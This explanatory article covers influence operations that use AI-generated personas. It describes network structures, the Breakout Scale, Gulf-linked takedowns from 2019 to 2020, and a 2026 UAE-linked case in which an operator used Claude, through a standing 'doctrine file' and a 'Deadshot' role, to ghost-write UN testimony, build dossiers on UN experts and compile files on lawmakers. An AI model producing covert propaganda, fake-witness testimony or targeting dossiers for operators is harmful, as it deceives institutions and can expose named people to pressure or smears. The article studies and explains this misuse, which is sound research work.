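# Influence operations that use AI-generated personas: state-linked and commercial networks, in the Gulf and elsewhere

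## What a network of AI-generated personas is, and who gets to see one

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, exile movements and companies that sell the service all run them. On social media they usually use a network of fake accounts. Each account has a persona: an invented nurse, student, reporter or retired official with a name, a photo and a short biography. Since about 2019, operators have made more and more of this material with generative AI, software that produces images, text or video on request. A generated persona is one whose photo, biography, posts or video were made at least partly with such software.

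Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company behind the Claude models, gives an example. Someone creates a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of one country, then uses them all to push the same political view for a week. The citizens and their opinions are invented, and a reader cannot tell from the posts who arranged them.

Definitions of an influence operation vary. A framework from the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, covers only operations that a state coordinates or supports in its own interest. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines one more broadly, as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions. A state-only definition would exclude five of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in 2026,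 because the company traced each of the five to a firm, a domestic partisan or an exile movement and identified no government behind it.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to enforce its rules. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines it as accounts working together under false identities to mislead people about who they are. Meta removes the accounts for that conduct, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. A network that posted only true statements would still break the rule, and one Russian network that Meta removed in 2026 spent part of its effort boosting genuine news articles. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, had already set out this principle in December 2019, when the company removed 344 Pages and several dozen accounts aimed at Georgians. Gleicher's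 *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (2019) linked them to a Georgian advertising agency and the Georgian government.

Open propaganda, spam and fraud can all look like covert influence operations. Open propaganda names its sponsor, as when a Russian state broadcaster airs the Kremlin's view under its own logo. It becomes covert when someone hides the sponsor. Anthropic describes a contractor who wrote for the state outlet Sputnik en Español and fed the same output to a supposedly independent Telegram channel. Spam and fraud use the same tools as influence operations, but to take people's money. Meta's 2026 report includes more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated bait to find victims for gift-card fraud, and about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that someone was probably storing for later use. Political operations and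 spam can also overlap. One political network run from France and Spain appears to have bought some of its fake profiles from account farms, and a Kenyan operator used one template both to produce batches of 50 political tweets and to advertise shops.

Sincere activists are harder to tell apart from persona networks, because people who agree share the same slogans and often organise. The difference is whether they are who they claim to be, not whether they believe what they say. Meta traced one pro-Ukrainian network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria who may have believed everything it published, but the network still published under the names of journalists who did not exist.

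### The parts of a network

The main accounts carry the message, and the operator wants real people to follow them. They pose as a local news brand, a campaign group or a single outspoken person. AI supplies the face, the biography and posts in the audience's language. One Instagram account introduced "Ani", 25, who moved between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia. Meta judged the persona likely AI-generated and attributed its network to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019.

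Amplification accounts like, share and comment to make the main accounts look popular, so their volume matters more than how developed each persona is. A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI service that wrote comments to fit each post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The Ukrainian-Bulgarian network still did some of its amplification by the older method of posting identical text from a cluster of accounts within moments. Meta took this repetition, which is absent when comments are written separately for each post, as a sign of scripting.

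A front organisation gives the accounts something to cite. It may be an invented institute, charity or newspaper, usually with a website, and AI can write the site's articles and invent its staff. The Ukrainian-Bulgarian network used language models to write articles for its news sites, mixed its political material in with them, and gave the invented reporters social media accounts to make their bylines more credible.

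The operator is the person or team that runs the accounts, sometimes for a paying client who stays hidden. Operators also use AI for office work. In the Central African Republic, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator who had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms and for help polishing their internal work reports. In some of Anthropic's cases, operators also reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

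### From profile photos to whole people

Generated faces first appeared in bulk in a network that Facebook removed on 20 December 2019. The network centred on The BL, a US-based media outlet, and Facebook linked it to the Epoch Media Group, an American media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working for the group. Facebook took down 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages, most of them outside the United States. The network had spent just under $9.5 million on advertising, including spending by genuine accounts.

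Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) had examined part of the network beforehand. DFRLab (2019) reported that dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, the first large-scale use the researchers knew of. An entry in the AI Incident Database gives a lower figure of 18 images. On either count, the AI-generated faces were a small part of the operation, and no evidence links them to its huge following. Other fake accounts used photos taken from elsewhere online. Operators had created some of the accounts in batches a few minutes apart, and some posted automatically through a scheduling tool. In some Facebook groups, every administrator was fake.

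The pictures came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real photographs. More than two-thirds of the influence operations that Meta removed in 2022 used GAN faces, according to LAist's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*. Ben Nimmo, who then led Meta's work on such threats, gave the likely reason, which is that a person who does not exist cannot complain and nobody can trace the picture to its real owner. GANs had trouble with details such as glasses, jewellery and backgrounds. Newer image models take written instructions, so an operator can correct or remove a pair of glasses, as DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) showed.

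By 2024, such networks were also using AI to write their text. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. Between them, they had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies, and in some cases reply to their own posts. All five also used hand-written or copied material. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in Michigan Public's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* that AI had not solved the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

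Meta's August 2026 report marks the next step. Every network that the company removed and described there had used some form of generative AI that Meta could identify, and it called this near-ubiquity a meaningful change from twelve months before. Meta drew out three trends:

- **Full personas.** Operators now combine generated text, pictures and video in one identity. A Russian network gave its invented analysts and journalists matching profile photos, face-to-camera videos, biographies and research articles.
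- **Automated production.** Several networks experimented with software that generates and distributes content with little human work on each item. The Israeli commenting system is Meta's example.
- **Usable video.** Networks linked to Russia, to Iran and to influence-for-hire firms all used generated video, from talking heads to animations and advertisements. ANO Dialog's Armenian network kept the faces in its videos consistent with its profile photos, which would once have taken considerable manual effort.

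"Some form" can mean anything from a single profile photo to an automated production line, and Meta's summaries of two of its nine case studies don't mention AI, so readers cannot tell how those operators used it. The finding also covers only networks that Meta caught and chose to publish. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of documented cases, found that the output often had poor grammar, broken text, watermarks on profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters. Meta could still identify most of the generated video it reviewed through forensic analysis, and it found the networks through their behaviour, technical indicators and the links between accounts. It concludes that such detection still works, which is plausible for the networks it found but untested for any it missed.

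### Who sees which part

AI companies see an influence operation as it is being produced, because the operator types in the plan, the target list and the draft posts, often before any account has published anything. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places their view between those of the "upstream" providers of email and internet access and the "downstream" platforms where the posts appear. Each company sees only what happens on its own systems. In the operation that it tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, Anthropic could read the operator's instructions but could not confirm whether the finished material reached its intended audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operator may also divide the work among several AI models. An operator in Bangladesh had Claude write about 1,500 image prompts, and since Claude could not make images,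 the pictures probably came from another company's system.

A platform can see an account's creation date, the devices and internet addresses it logs in from, its followers, and who pays for its advertisements and in what currency. Operators know this and route their connections through other countries. The platform cannot see in the same detail what operators do on a rival's service or in a chatbot.

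Outside researchers and journalists work mainly from public traces such as web registrations, repeated wording and follower lists, but they can still identify a network before the platform acts. Snopes (2019) had already reported that The BL's social media presence relied on fraudulent tactics, and it publicly challenged Facebook over its inaction a week before the removal. Occasionally, journalists also obtain leaked documents. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories published details of a surveillance vendor's brochure, found in leaked Colombian military files. Three years later, Anthropic banned an account that was building a product very similar to the one the brochure described. Government agencies use the same public traces and can also compel the release of records that reporters cannot get.

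Companies that each see part of a network can sometimes combine their findings. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation. OpenAI used that report to find ChatGPT accounts run by the same people, who were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then linked the operation's Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

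Companies that see different parts of a network can also get quite different impressions of it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Meta acted against the people promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Using information from OpenAI, Meta found 24 accounts and Pages with about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram. OpenAI had seen the operators write prompts in Russian, and it also traced them to Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

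### The Breakout Scale

Investigators have access to different evidence, so they need a measure of reach that relies on public evidence. Most use the one in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, published in 2020 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. It sorts operations by how many platforms and communities the content has reached, and then by who outside social media picks it up. Nimmo wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI, which now uses the scale to grade its own cases.

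| Category | What investigators must observe | Example of a rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets (Anthropic) |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Four networks that posted about elections in 2024 (OpenAI) |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute, at the lower end (OpenAI) |
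| Four | Mainstream media outside social media amplify the content | Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None in Anthropic's 2026 report |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None in Anthropic's 2026 report |

The companies apply the categories loosely. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. That sounds closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definition. Its Category Four rating for the Central African case rests partly on daily broadcasts by a radio station that the Russian mercenary Wagner Group created and funded, according to the investigative project All Eyes on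 Wagner. An operator that controls a station can reach listeners without persuading an independent editor. A rating is therefore best read with the reason given for it.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale tracks how far content travels without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. That suits operations seeking a large audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale fits badly when operations have other aims, such as having personas settle into a community and build relationships one conversation at a time. A persona that won the trust of a dozen well-placed people in a single online group would rate no higher than Category One unless something those people did as a result became known.

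## An operation tied to Emirati officials, 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published its findings on an influence operation that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The company calls the case GTG-84002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). The operator used Claude to work against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE over the war in Sudan. The operation had about 300 fake social media accounts, but the operator intended much of the work for a few readers, including UN delegates and senior Emirati officials.

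### Sudan's war and the Emirati interest in it

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Aid workers put the death toll at more than 200,000, and more than 12 million people have fled their homes, according to *Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas.

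UN experts and others have repeatedly accused the UAE of backing the RSF, which the UAE denies. In early September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan described how fighters, training, weapons and supplies reached the RSF through Chad, Libya and Somalia. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026), an English version of the AFP story, summarises the finding. The mission pointed to private companies, middlemen and recruiters operating from countries including the UAE and Colombia, which is a narrower claim than that the Emirati government sent the weapons.

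The Muslim Brotherhood, founded in Egypt in 1928, is a Sunni movement with branches and sympathisers in many countries. The UAE has listed it as a terrorist organisation since 2014. In Sudan, Islamists were central to Omar al-Bashir's government until the army removed him in 2019. The army's critics say it still has ties to the Brotherhood, which the army denies. The operation's two themes support each other because, if foreign governments come to see the army as an instrument of the Brotherhood, the RSF and anyone accused of helping it look better by comparison.

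The UAE also had a candidate for UN secretary-general that autumn, the diplomat Lana Nusseibeh. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) accused her of a long record of whitewashing Emirati abuses in Sudan and Yemen. Anthropic does not connect the candidacy to the operation, but the candidacy gave the UAE one more reason to care about its reputation at the UN.

### "Deadshot" and the doctrine file

The operator ran the AI assistant Claude through a private platform and had it play a character called "Deadshot" while it worked. Deadshot was not one of the fake accounts and had no public followers. Some news coverage confuses the two. The story in Estado de Minas says the virtual personality itself called for the campaign, which makes Deadshot sound like an invented activist.

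The call came from a master doctrine file that the operator had built into the platform's setup. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so users who want consistent work over months have to supply the background each time. The file did this automatically, giving Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood ...".

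The operator then added a topic from the news, and Claude combined it with the doctrine to produce a finished document. According to Anthropic, these included official-looking intelligence briefs, reports in the name of a copied organisation, speeches for the UN and profiles of individuals. The operator ran five lines of work at once and coordinated their messages and targets.

Anthropic attributes all this to "a single actor", which may not mean one person. In its Kenyan case, the company uses the same phrase and then refers to "the people behind" the operation. Any competent researcher could write two speeches and a few dozen profiles without AI, but also producing reports and briefings and running a network of 300 accounts would normally take a team. If one person did all of it, the doctrine file helps to explain how.

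### About 300 accounts

The largest line of work by number of accounts was a network of what Anthropic calls "inauthentic influencers". Anthropic found that the network had central funding and coordination, although the accounts were meant to look unconnected. An internal report from the operation called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". That is good evidence of intent, because it shows the people involved knew the appearance of independence was valuable and false.

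In the one dated example Anthropic gives, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics on 4 June 2026 under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. Genuine campaigners also share ready-made graphics, so the case for coordination depends more on the internal documents. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 300 accounts took part or how many people saw the posts.

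It is also unclear how far these personas were AI-generated. Anthropic does not mention AI-generated faces or biographies in this case study, though it does mention AI-generated profile photos in its case study on a French advertising agency. There is little evidence that AI wrote the posts either. Al-Monitor includes social media content in its list of what Claude produced, but Anthropic's description of the workflow lists only briefs, reports, testimony and profiles. The graphics probably came from another tool, as in the Bangladeshi case.

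The words "influencer" and "funded" also leave unclear whether the operator invented the account holders, bought existing accounts or paid real people to post under false pretences. Only invented account holders would be personas in the full sense. The case does document the use of AI for the planning and paperwork behind a network of fake accounts.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the operation was active on several social media platforms. Anthropic wrote that a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, which it could not confirm. As with the Bangladeshi operation, Anthropic offers no evidence that the content reached several communities, so Category Two would be equally defensible. Neither rating covers the speeches and files that the operator prepared for particular people.

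### A borrowed name and two speeches for the UN

The next two lines of work concerned the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can speak at its sessions if they have consultative status with the UN. An operator can't address the Council through an anonymous account on X, and so needs an organisation and a person to speak for it.

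The operator created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and used it to publish human rights reports that Anthropic describes as "state-authored". In the same case study, Anthropic also writes that the operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation in connection with the UN testimony. Anthropic names neither organisation, so they may be two separate groups or one Sudanese group based in Switzerland.

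The operator also had Claude write full testimony for two named people to deliver at the Council's 62nd session, held in the summer of 2026, and instructed it not to mention the UAE in either speech. According to Anthropic, the aim was to present the UN with material that served one party to the conflict as if it came from independent local witnesses.

Diplomats and campaigners at the UN often read out speeches that colleagues have drafted. This operation was deceptive because it hid who had written the speeches and for whom. Anthropic has not published them, so outsiders can't judge whether the abuses they described took place. Both sides in Sudan have committed well-documented atrocities, and the testimony could have been entirely accurate and still misled the Council about its source. It is also unknown whether the two speakers knew where their words came from. They could have been willing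 participants, or people with real experiences who accepted help from what they took to be a human rights group.

Anthropic contradicts itself on whether anyone delivered the testimony. Its summary of trends across all nine influence operations lists "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among its observations. In the case study, Anthropic describes delivery only as the operator's goal and says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The audience for a speech to the Council is the Council, so testimony delivered in a live session would presumably have reached it.

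The case study is the better guide because it is more detailed and states its limits. News reports mostly followed it. Sergie (2026), in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, wrote for the news site Semafor that the testimony was "to be used at the UN". Adam Abkar Issa's column on the Sudanese site Sudanile, *عندما يصنع الذكاء الاصطناعي .(الحقيقة)* (عيسى, 2026), went further in its headline, which described a campaign of digital fakery that had turned into a UN platform. On the present evidence, that is possible but not established.

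Anyone who knew the name of either speaker or of the organisation could look for the speech, because the Council broadcasts its public meetings and keeps the recordings. Anthropic may have withheld the names to protect people who were deceived, or who could face reprisals in Sudan, but it could correct whichever of its two statements is wrong without naming anyone. It also hasn't said when it banned the operator, so readers can't tell whether the ban came before or after the session.

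### Files on lawmakers, journalists and UN experts

The operator had Claude research 18 members of the European Parliament, along with prominent journalists, and compile a detailed personal file on each. Anthropic doesn't report how the 18 were chosen from the Parliament's 720 members. These files are more worrying than the notes lobbyists legally keep on lawmakers' votes and interests, because the same operator was running fake accounts and a front organisation, and could have used the files to choose whom to flatter, pressure or smear. Anthropic calls them targeting lists but doesn't describe the operator approaching anyone on them.

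Finally, the operation produced dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a country or a theme. They are unpaid and have no power to compel anyone, so their influence depends heavily on their reputation for fairness. A dossier that damages this reputation can weaken a rapporteur's findings without answering any of them. Estado de Minas says the dossiers were meant to discredit the experts, and Anthropic calls them "counter-accountability dossiers".

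As with the testimony, Anthropic could not confirm that any of the dossiers reached their intended readers. Several of the operation's products were ready for delivery to senior Emirati officials, so some of the dossiers may have been meant for them rather than for the press or the UN. If so, compiling them was closer to intelligence gathering than to propaganda, at least until someone used them.

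### The evidence for a link to the UAE

Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with "high confidence". It published the following grounds:

- The doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.
- The operator prepared several of the documents for direct delivery to such officials.
- The operator funded the social media network that amplified the content, and internal reporting showed an effort to hide that the network was state-directed.

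The named recipients are the strongest evidence of a link to Emirati officials, because the operator had little reason to invent them in a private file. They show whom the work was for but not who ordered it, since a consultant hoping for a contract might also address unrequested work to powerful people. The funding shows that the network was not a spontaneous movement, but Anthropic traces the money only as far as the operator, not to a ministry or other state body. The choice of targets and the care taken to keep the UAE out of the speeches both fit Emirati interests, but a private supporter of the UAE might have made the same choices.

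The evidence makes a tie to officials likely, but it less clearly supports the case study's title, which calls the operation "UAE-directed". Direction means that officials gave instructions, and Anthropic has published none. The company may well have unpublished evidence, such as payment details and login records. If its high confidence is based on such material, readers have to take it on trust. The story in Estado de Minas goes further than Anthropic by attributing the operation to the Emirati government as a whole.

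The text of the case study does not identify the operator, the officials, the copied organisations, the two speakers or any of the people in the files. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigation, whereas its Central African case began with an outside tip. It shared technical indicators with other companies in the industry, which may be able to check parts of the account, such as who ran the 300 accounts. So far, though, the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's account. Analysts raised a similar problem with an earlier Anthropic report, which attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-linked group in November 2025. According to the Express Tribune, they objected that Anthropic had not released the technical evidence others would need to verify the claim.

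Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the personal files would harm the people in them, and a detailed account of how Anthropic caught the operator would help others avoid detection. Anthropic also doesn't name the ministry or agency that the officials worked for, and those reasons apply less clearly to that omission.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its AI model. It also has Emirati investment, which the case study should have mentioned but didn't. Three months before the case study came out, Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of the company. The investment probably makes the accusation more credible, since a company has little to gain by wrongly accusing the government of one of its investors. It could also have made Anthropic more reluctant to name particular officials,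 though there is no evidence that it did.

### The Emirati response

AFP asked the Emirati authorities for comment on Anthropic's findings and got no immediate reply, according to Estado de Minas. The UAE's public statements from around that time concern the war itself. In *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, Ata reported for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News that the UAE had rejected a UN report on its alleged role. The government said it supplied no arms, complied fully with sanctions and continued to send humanitarian aid, and it called for stronger UN sanctions.

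The argument continued through the autumn. In November, *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026), an article from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, described a long denial in response to a UN report on the subject. These denials deal with weapons and fighters. They don't address whether Emirati officials received briefings from an operator who was running fake accounts, so they could be true even if the government was responsible for that operation.

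The operation's themes were not unusual either. Middle East Eye has described a wider circle of Emirati-aligned commentators who are also hostile to the Brotherhood, but this does not show that they had any connection with this operator.

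## Other networks linked to the Gulf, 2019 to 2026

Networks of fake accounts were attacking the Muslim Brotherhood and posing as Sudanese citizens years before Anthropic found the "Deadshot" operator. Many of them had some link to the Gulf, but the kind of link varied. An operation can be run from the Gulf, or it can be paid for from the Gulf and run from somewhere else. Mediapart's *Leaked data shows extent of UAE's meddling in France*, for example, describes a network in France that the Swiss company Alp Services coordinated for the UAE. The network used fake online identities to damage the UAE's opponents, and the company sent information to an Emirati intelligence agent. An operation can also favour a Gulf government without any tie to it, because companies, exiles and political allies may have their own reasons to praise Abu Dhabi or attack Qatar.

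Public evidence rarely settles which of these applies. A platform can often tell where the operators are, but it seldom knows who hired them.

### Marketing firms, 2019 and 2020

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. The boycott lasted until January 2021. During that time, Facebook and Twitter removed several networks that supported the boycotting countries, and traced most of them to marketing firms.

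In August 2019, Facebook linked a network on its platform to two firms, New Waves in Egypt and Newave in the UAE (Gleicher, 2019). The operators used fake and hijacked accounts to run Pages posing as local news outlets in countries such as Libya and Sudan. They mixed posts about fashion, animals and crafts with claims that Qatar and Turkey supported terrorist groups. More than 13.7 million accounts followed at least one Page, though many may have done so for the non-political posts. The network spent about $167,000 on advertisements, mostly in US dollars and Emirati dirhams. The payments in dirhams suggest that some of the money came from the UAE, but Facebook named no client.

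Facebook removed an unconnected Saudi network at the same time. Its invented personas praised Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and questioned the credibility of Al Jazeera, the Qatari state-funded broadcaster, and of Amnesty International. Gleicher linked the network to "individuals associated with the government of Saudi Arabia", a more direct claim than Facebook made about the UAE. The Saudi government's media office told Reuters that it had no knowledge of the accounts and did not know why Facebook had linked them to the government, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Removes 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour' From UAE, Egypt, Saudi Arabia*. In its notice, Facebook credited public reporting by the investigative group Bellingcat but didn't set out the evidence for the link.

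Twitter followed in September. According to its statement, quoted in Al-Bab's *Twitter shuts down 'manipulative' accounts in the Middle East*, it removed 271 accounts that a technology company called DotDev had created and managed. It also removed 4,248 accounts that operated only from the UAE and mainly targeted Qatar and Yemen, many of them using false personas. DotDev had an Emirati web address, and Twitter described it as operating in both the UAE and Egypt. However, Grossman, Khadija H. and colleagues (2020) found DotDev job advertisements only for posts in Egypt, and concluded in *Blame it on Iran, Qatar, and Turkey* that the company ran mainly from there.

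In October 2019 Facebook removed a network that promoted the UAE, including its first astronaut, and criticised Qatar and the Muslim Brotherhood. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in UAE, Nigeria, Indonesia and Egypt*, Gleicher (2019) linked the network to Charles Communications in the UAE, MintReach in Nigeria and Flexell in Egypt. DFRLab's *UAE Facebook pages targeted Qatar and Muslim Brotherhood* (2019) described Charles Communications as a for-profit marketing firm. Facebook also removed a separate network that it linked to El Fagr, an Egyptian newspaper. That network supported the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. About 5.6 million accounts followed its Pages, some of which the operators appeared to have bought. Facebook reported no Gulf sponsor. Egypt was part of the boycott of Qatar, so an Egyptian newspaper could have taken these positions without being paid from abroad.

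### Smaat and its government clients

The largest removal came in December 2019. Twitter's *New disclosures to our archive of state-backed information operations* attributed 5,929 accounts to a "significant state-backed information operation" from Saudi Arabia and placed them within a wider network of more than 88,000 accounts that posted spam. The notice describes the 5,929 both as the core of the network and as a random sample of it, so it is unclear how many of the other 82,000 did political work.

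Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm, managed the accounts. Its website listed Coca-Cola, Toyota and Dunkin' Donuts among its clients. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* found that the accounts hid commercial and political posts among large amounts of automated religious, sports and poetry content. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the accounts posted thousands of tweets denying that the crown prince was involved. They also defended Dunkin' Donuts, which had advertised its cheap coffee with a four-finger gesture that the Muslim Brotherhood has used.

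Smaat had close ties to the Saudi state. According to the Stanford researchers, its co-founder Ahmed Almutairi was an agent of the royal family who had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on government critics, and he was wanted by the FBI. DW's *Twitter cuts some 6,000 Saudi-linked accounts* adds that Smaat ran social media for many Saudi government departments. But *Analysis of Twitter Takedown of State-Backed Operation*, the full Stanford report, quotes Twitter as saying that Smaat appeared to have acted for its clients "but not necessarily with the knowledge of" them. Twitter therefore called the operation state-backed without establishing that any particular department had asked for it.

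### The return of New Waves, and a hashtag about Libya

New Waves and Flexell soon returned to Facebook, which removed a second set of their accounts in February 2020 and banned both companies. DFRLab's *Facebook shuts down Egyptian disinformation network, bans two marketing companies* (2020) examined part of the network and confirmed its link to New Waves but not to Flexell. Most of the accounts posed as women, using stolen photos of real people. The supposed administrators of one Facebook group used photos of a Lebanese writer, an Egyptian actress and an Iranian model. DFRLab noted a New York Times report that New Waves' owner, Amr Hussein, was a former military officer and self-described expert in "internet warfare". DFRLab thought the true source of the activity would probably never be known, because nobody outside the firms knew who their clients were.

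In April 2020 Twitter disclosed 5,350 more accounts, which connected DotDev's network to Smaat's. The investigation began with a tip from Stanford about a hashtag calling Fayez al-Sarraj, then Libya's prime minister, a traitor for signing a maritime agreement with Turkey. Grossman and colleagues traced the hashtag to a tweet on 8 December 2019 from an account that claimed to be Qatari. Nobody liked, shared or answered the tweet. The account used the hashtag twice more within about ten minutes, addressing well-known commentators. Different accounts then posted similar pictures minutes apart, and a quarter of all uses fell within two hours on 10 December. By 12 December, 993 accounts had used the hashtag 2,429 times. That day Khalifa Haftar, the commander fighting Sarraj's government, announced a new offensive on Tripoli.

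The hashtag never became popular among real users, but several news sites reported on it. One Egyptian site wrote that large numbers of Libyans were sharing it. Twitter later suspended every account whose tweets the article had embedded. Grossman and colleagues use the term "hashtag laundering" for news coverage that makes a manufactured trend look like real public feeling.

More of the 5,350 accounts claimed to be in Sudan than in any other country. They mostly used the politics of their claimed home countries to criticise Turkey, Qatar and Iran. A few had more than half a million followers, while many had one or none. The accounts also advertised loan repayment and a Riyadh cleaning company.

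| Removal | Size | Operator named | Government link stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, August 2019 | 259 accounts, 102 Pages, 17 Instagram accounts | New Waves (Egypt), Newave (UAE) | None | Gleicher |
| Facebook, August 2019 | 217 accounts, 144 Pages, 31 Instagram accounts | Unnamed people | Individuals associated with the Saudi government | Gleicher |
| Twitter, September 2019 | 271 accounts | DotDev (UAE and Egypt) | State-backed, no body named | Al-Bab |
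| Twitter, September 2019 | 4,248 accounts | None (UAE) | State-backed, no body named | Al-Bab |
| Facebook, October 2019 | 211 accounts, 107 Pages, 87 Instagram accounts | Charles Communications (UAE), MintReach (Nigeria), Flexell (Egypt) | None | Gleicher |
| Facebook, October 2019 | 163 accounts, 51 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | El Fagr (Egypt) | None | Gleicher |
| Twitter, December 2019 | More than 88,000 accounts, 5,929 of them disclosed | Smaat (Saudi Arabia) | State-backed, no body named | Twitter, Stanford Internet Observatory |
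| Facebook, February 2020 | 333 accounts, 195 Pages, 1,194 Instagram accounts | New Waves, Flexell (Egypt) | None | DFRLab |
| Twitter, April 2020 | 5,350 accounts | Links to DotDev and Smaat | State-backed, no body named | Grossman and colleagues |

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of April 2020 Twitter takedowns* (2020) also describes two related removals from that spring. Facebook took down 55 Pages that it attributed to Maat, an Egyptian marketing firm, and Twitter removed 2,541 accounts tied to El Fagr.

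### Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait

Saudi Arabia's government is the only one in the Gulf that Facebook linked to specific people in these removals. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Saudi Arabia* counts 11,318 accounts in the four datasets that Twitter attributed to Saudi state-backed operations, but 5,350 of them belong to the April 2020 set, which operators also ran from Egypt and the UAE. In September 2019 Twitter also removed six accounts tied to Saudi state media that posed as independent news outlets. It separately suspended Saud al-Qahtani, a close associate of the crown prince. Al-Bab cites a Washington Post report that he had used automated accounts against Qatar.

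Some campaigns of this kind use real people. Forbidden Stories has described a Saudi-led harassment campaign against the Al Jazeera journalist Ghada Oueiss in which American influencers took part. Marc Owen Jones, a researcher who studied the attacks, said that Americans who repeat Saudi talking points can spread them to their own networks.

Qatar appears in this record mostly as a target. ASPI's *United Arab Emirates* mentions automated accounts that allegedly spread negative stories about it during the 2017 crisis, and nearly every network in the table attacked Qatar. The notices name no operator in Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait. Some accounts in the April 2020 set claimed to be in Qatar or Bahrain, but operators can invent a persona's location. The absence of named operators is weak evidence that the three governments ran no influence operations, since the notices cover only what two American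 companies found and chose to publish over nine months.

### Columnists who did not exist

In July 2020 The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed at least 19 invented writers. Over the previous year, more than 90 opinion articles had appeared under their names in 46 publications, including the Washington Examiner, the Jerusalem Post and the South China Morning Post. The articles praised the UAE and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. One of the invented writers, "Raphael Badani", had a column at the American outlet Newsmax and was presented as a geopolitical risk consultant. His photos belonged to a businessman in San Diego who did not know they were being used.

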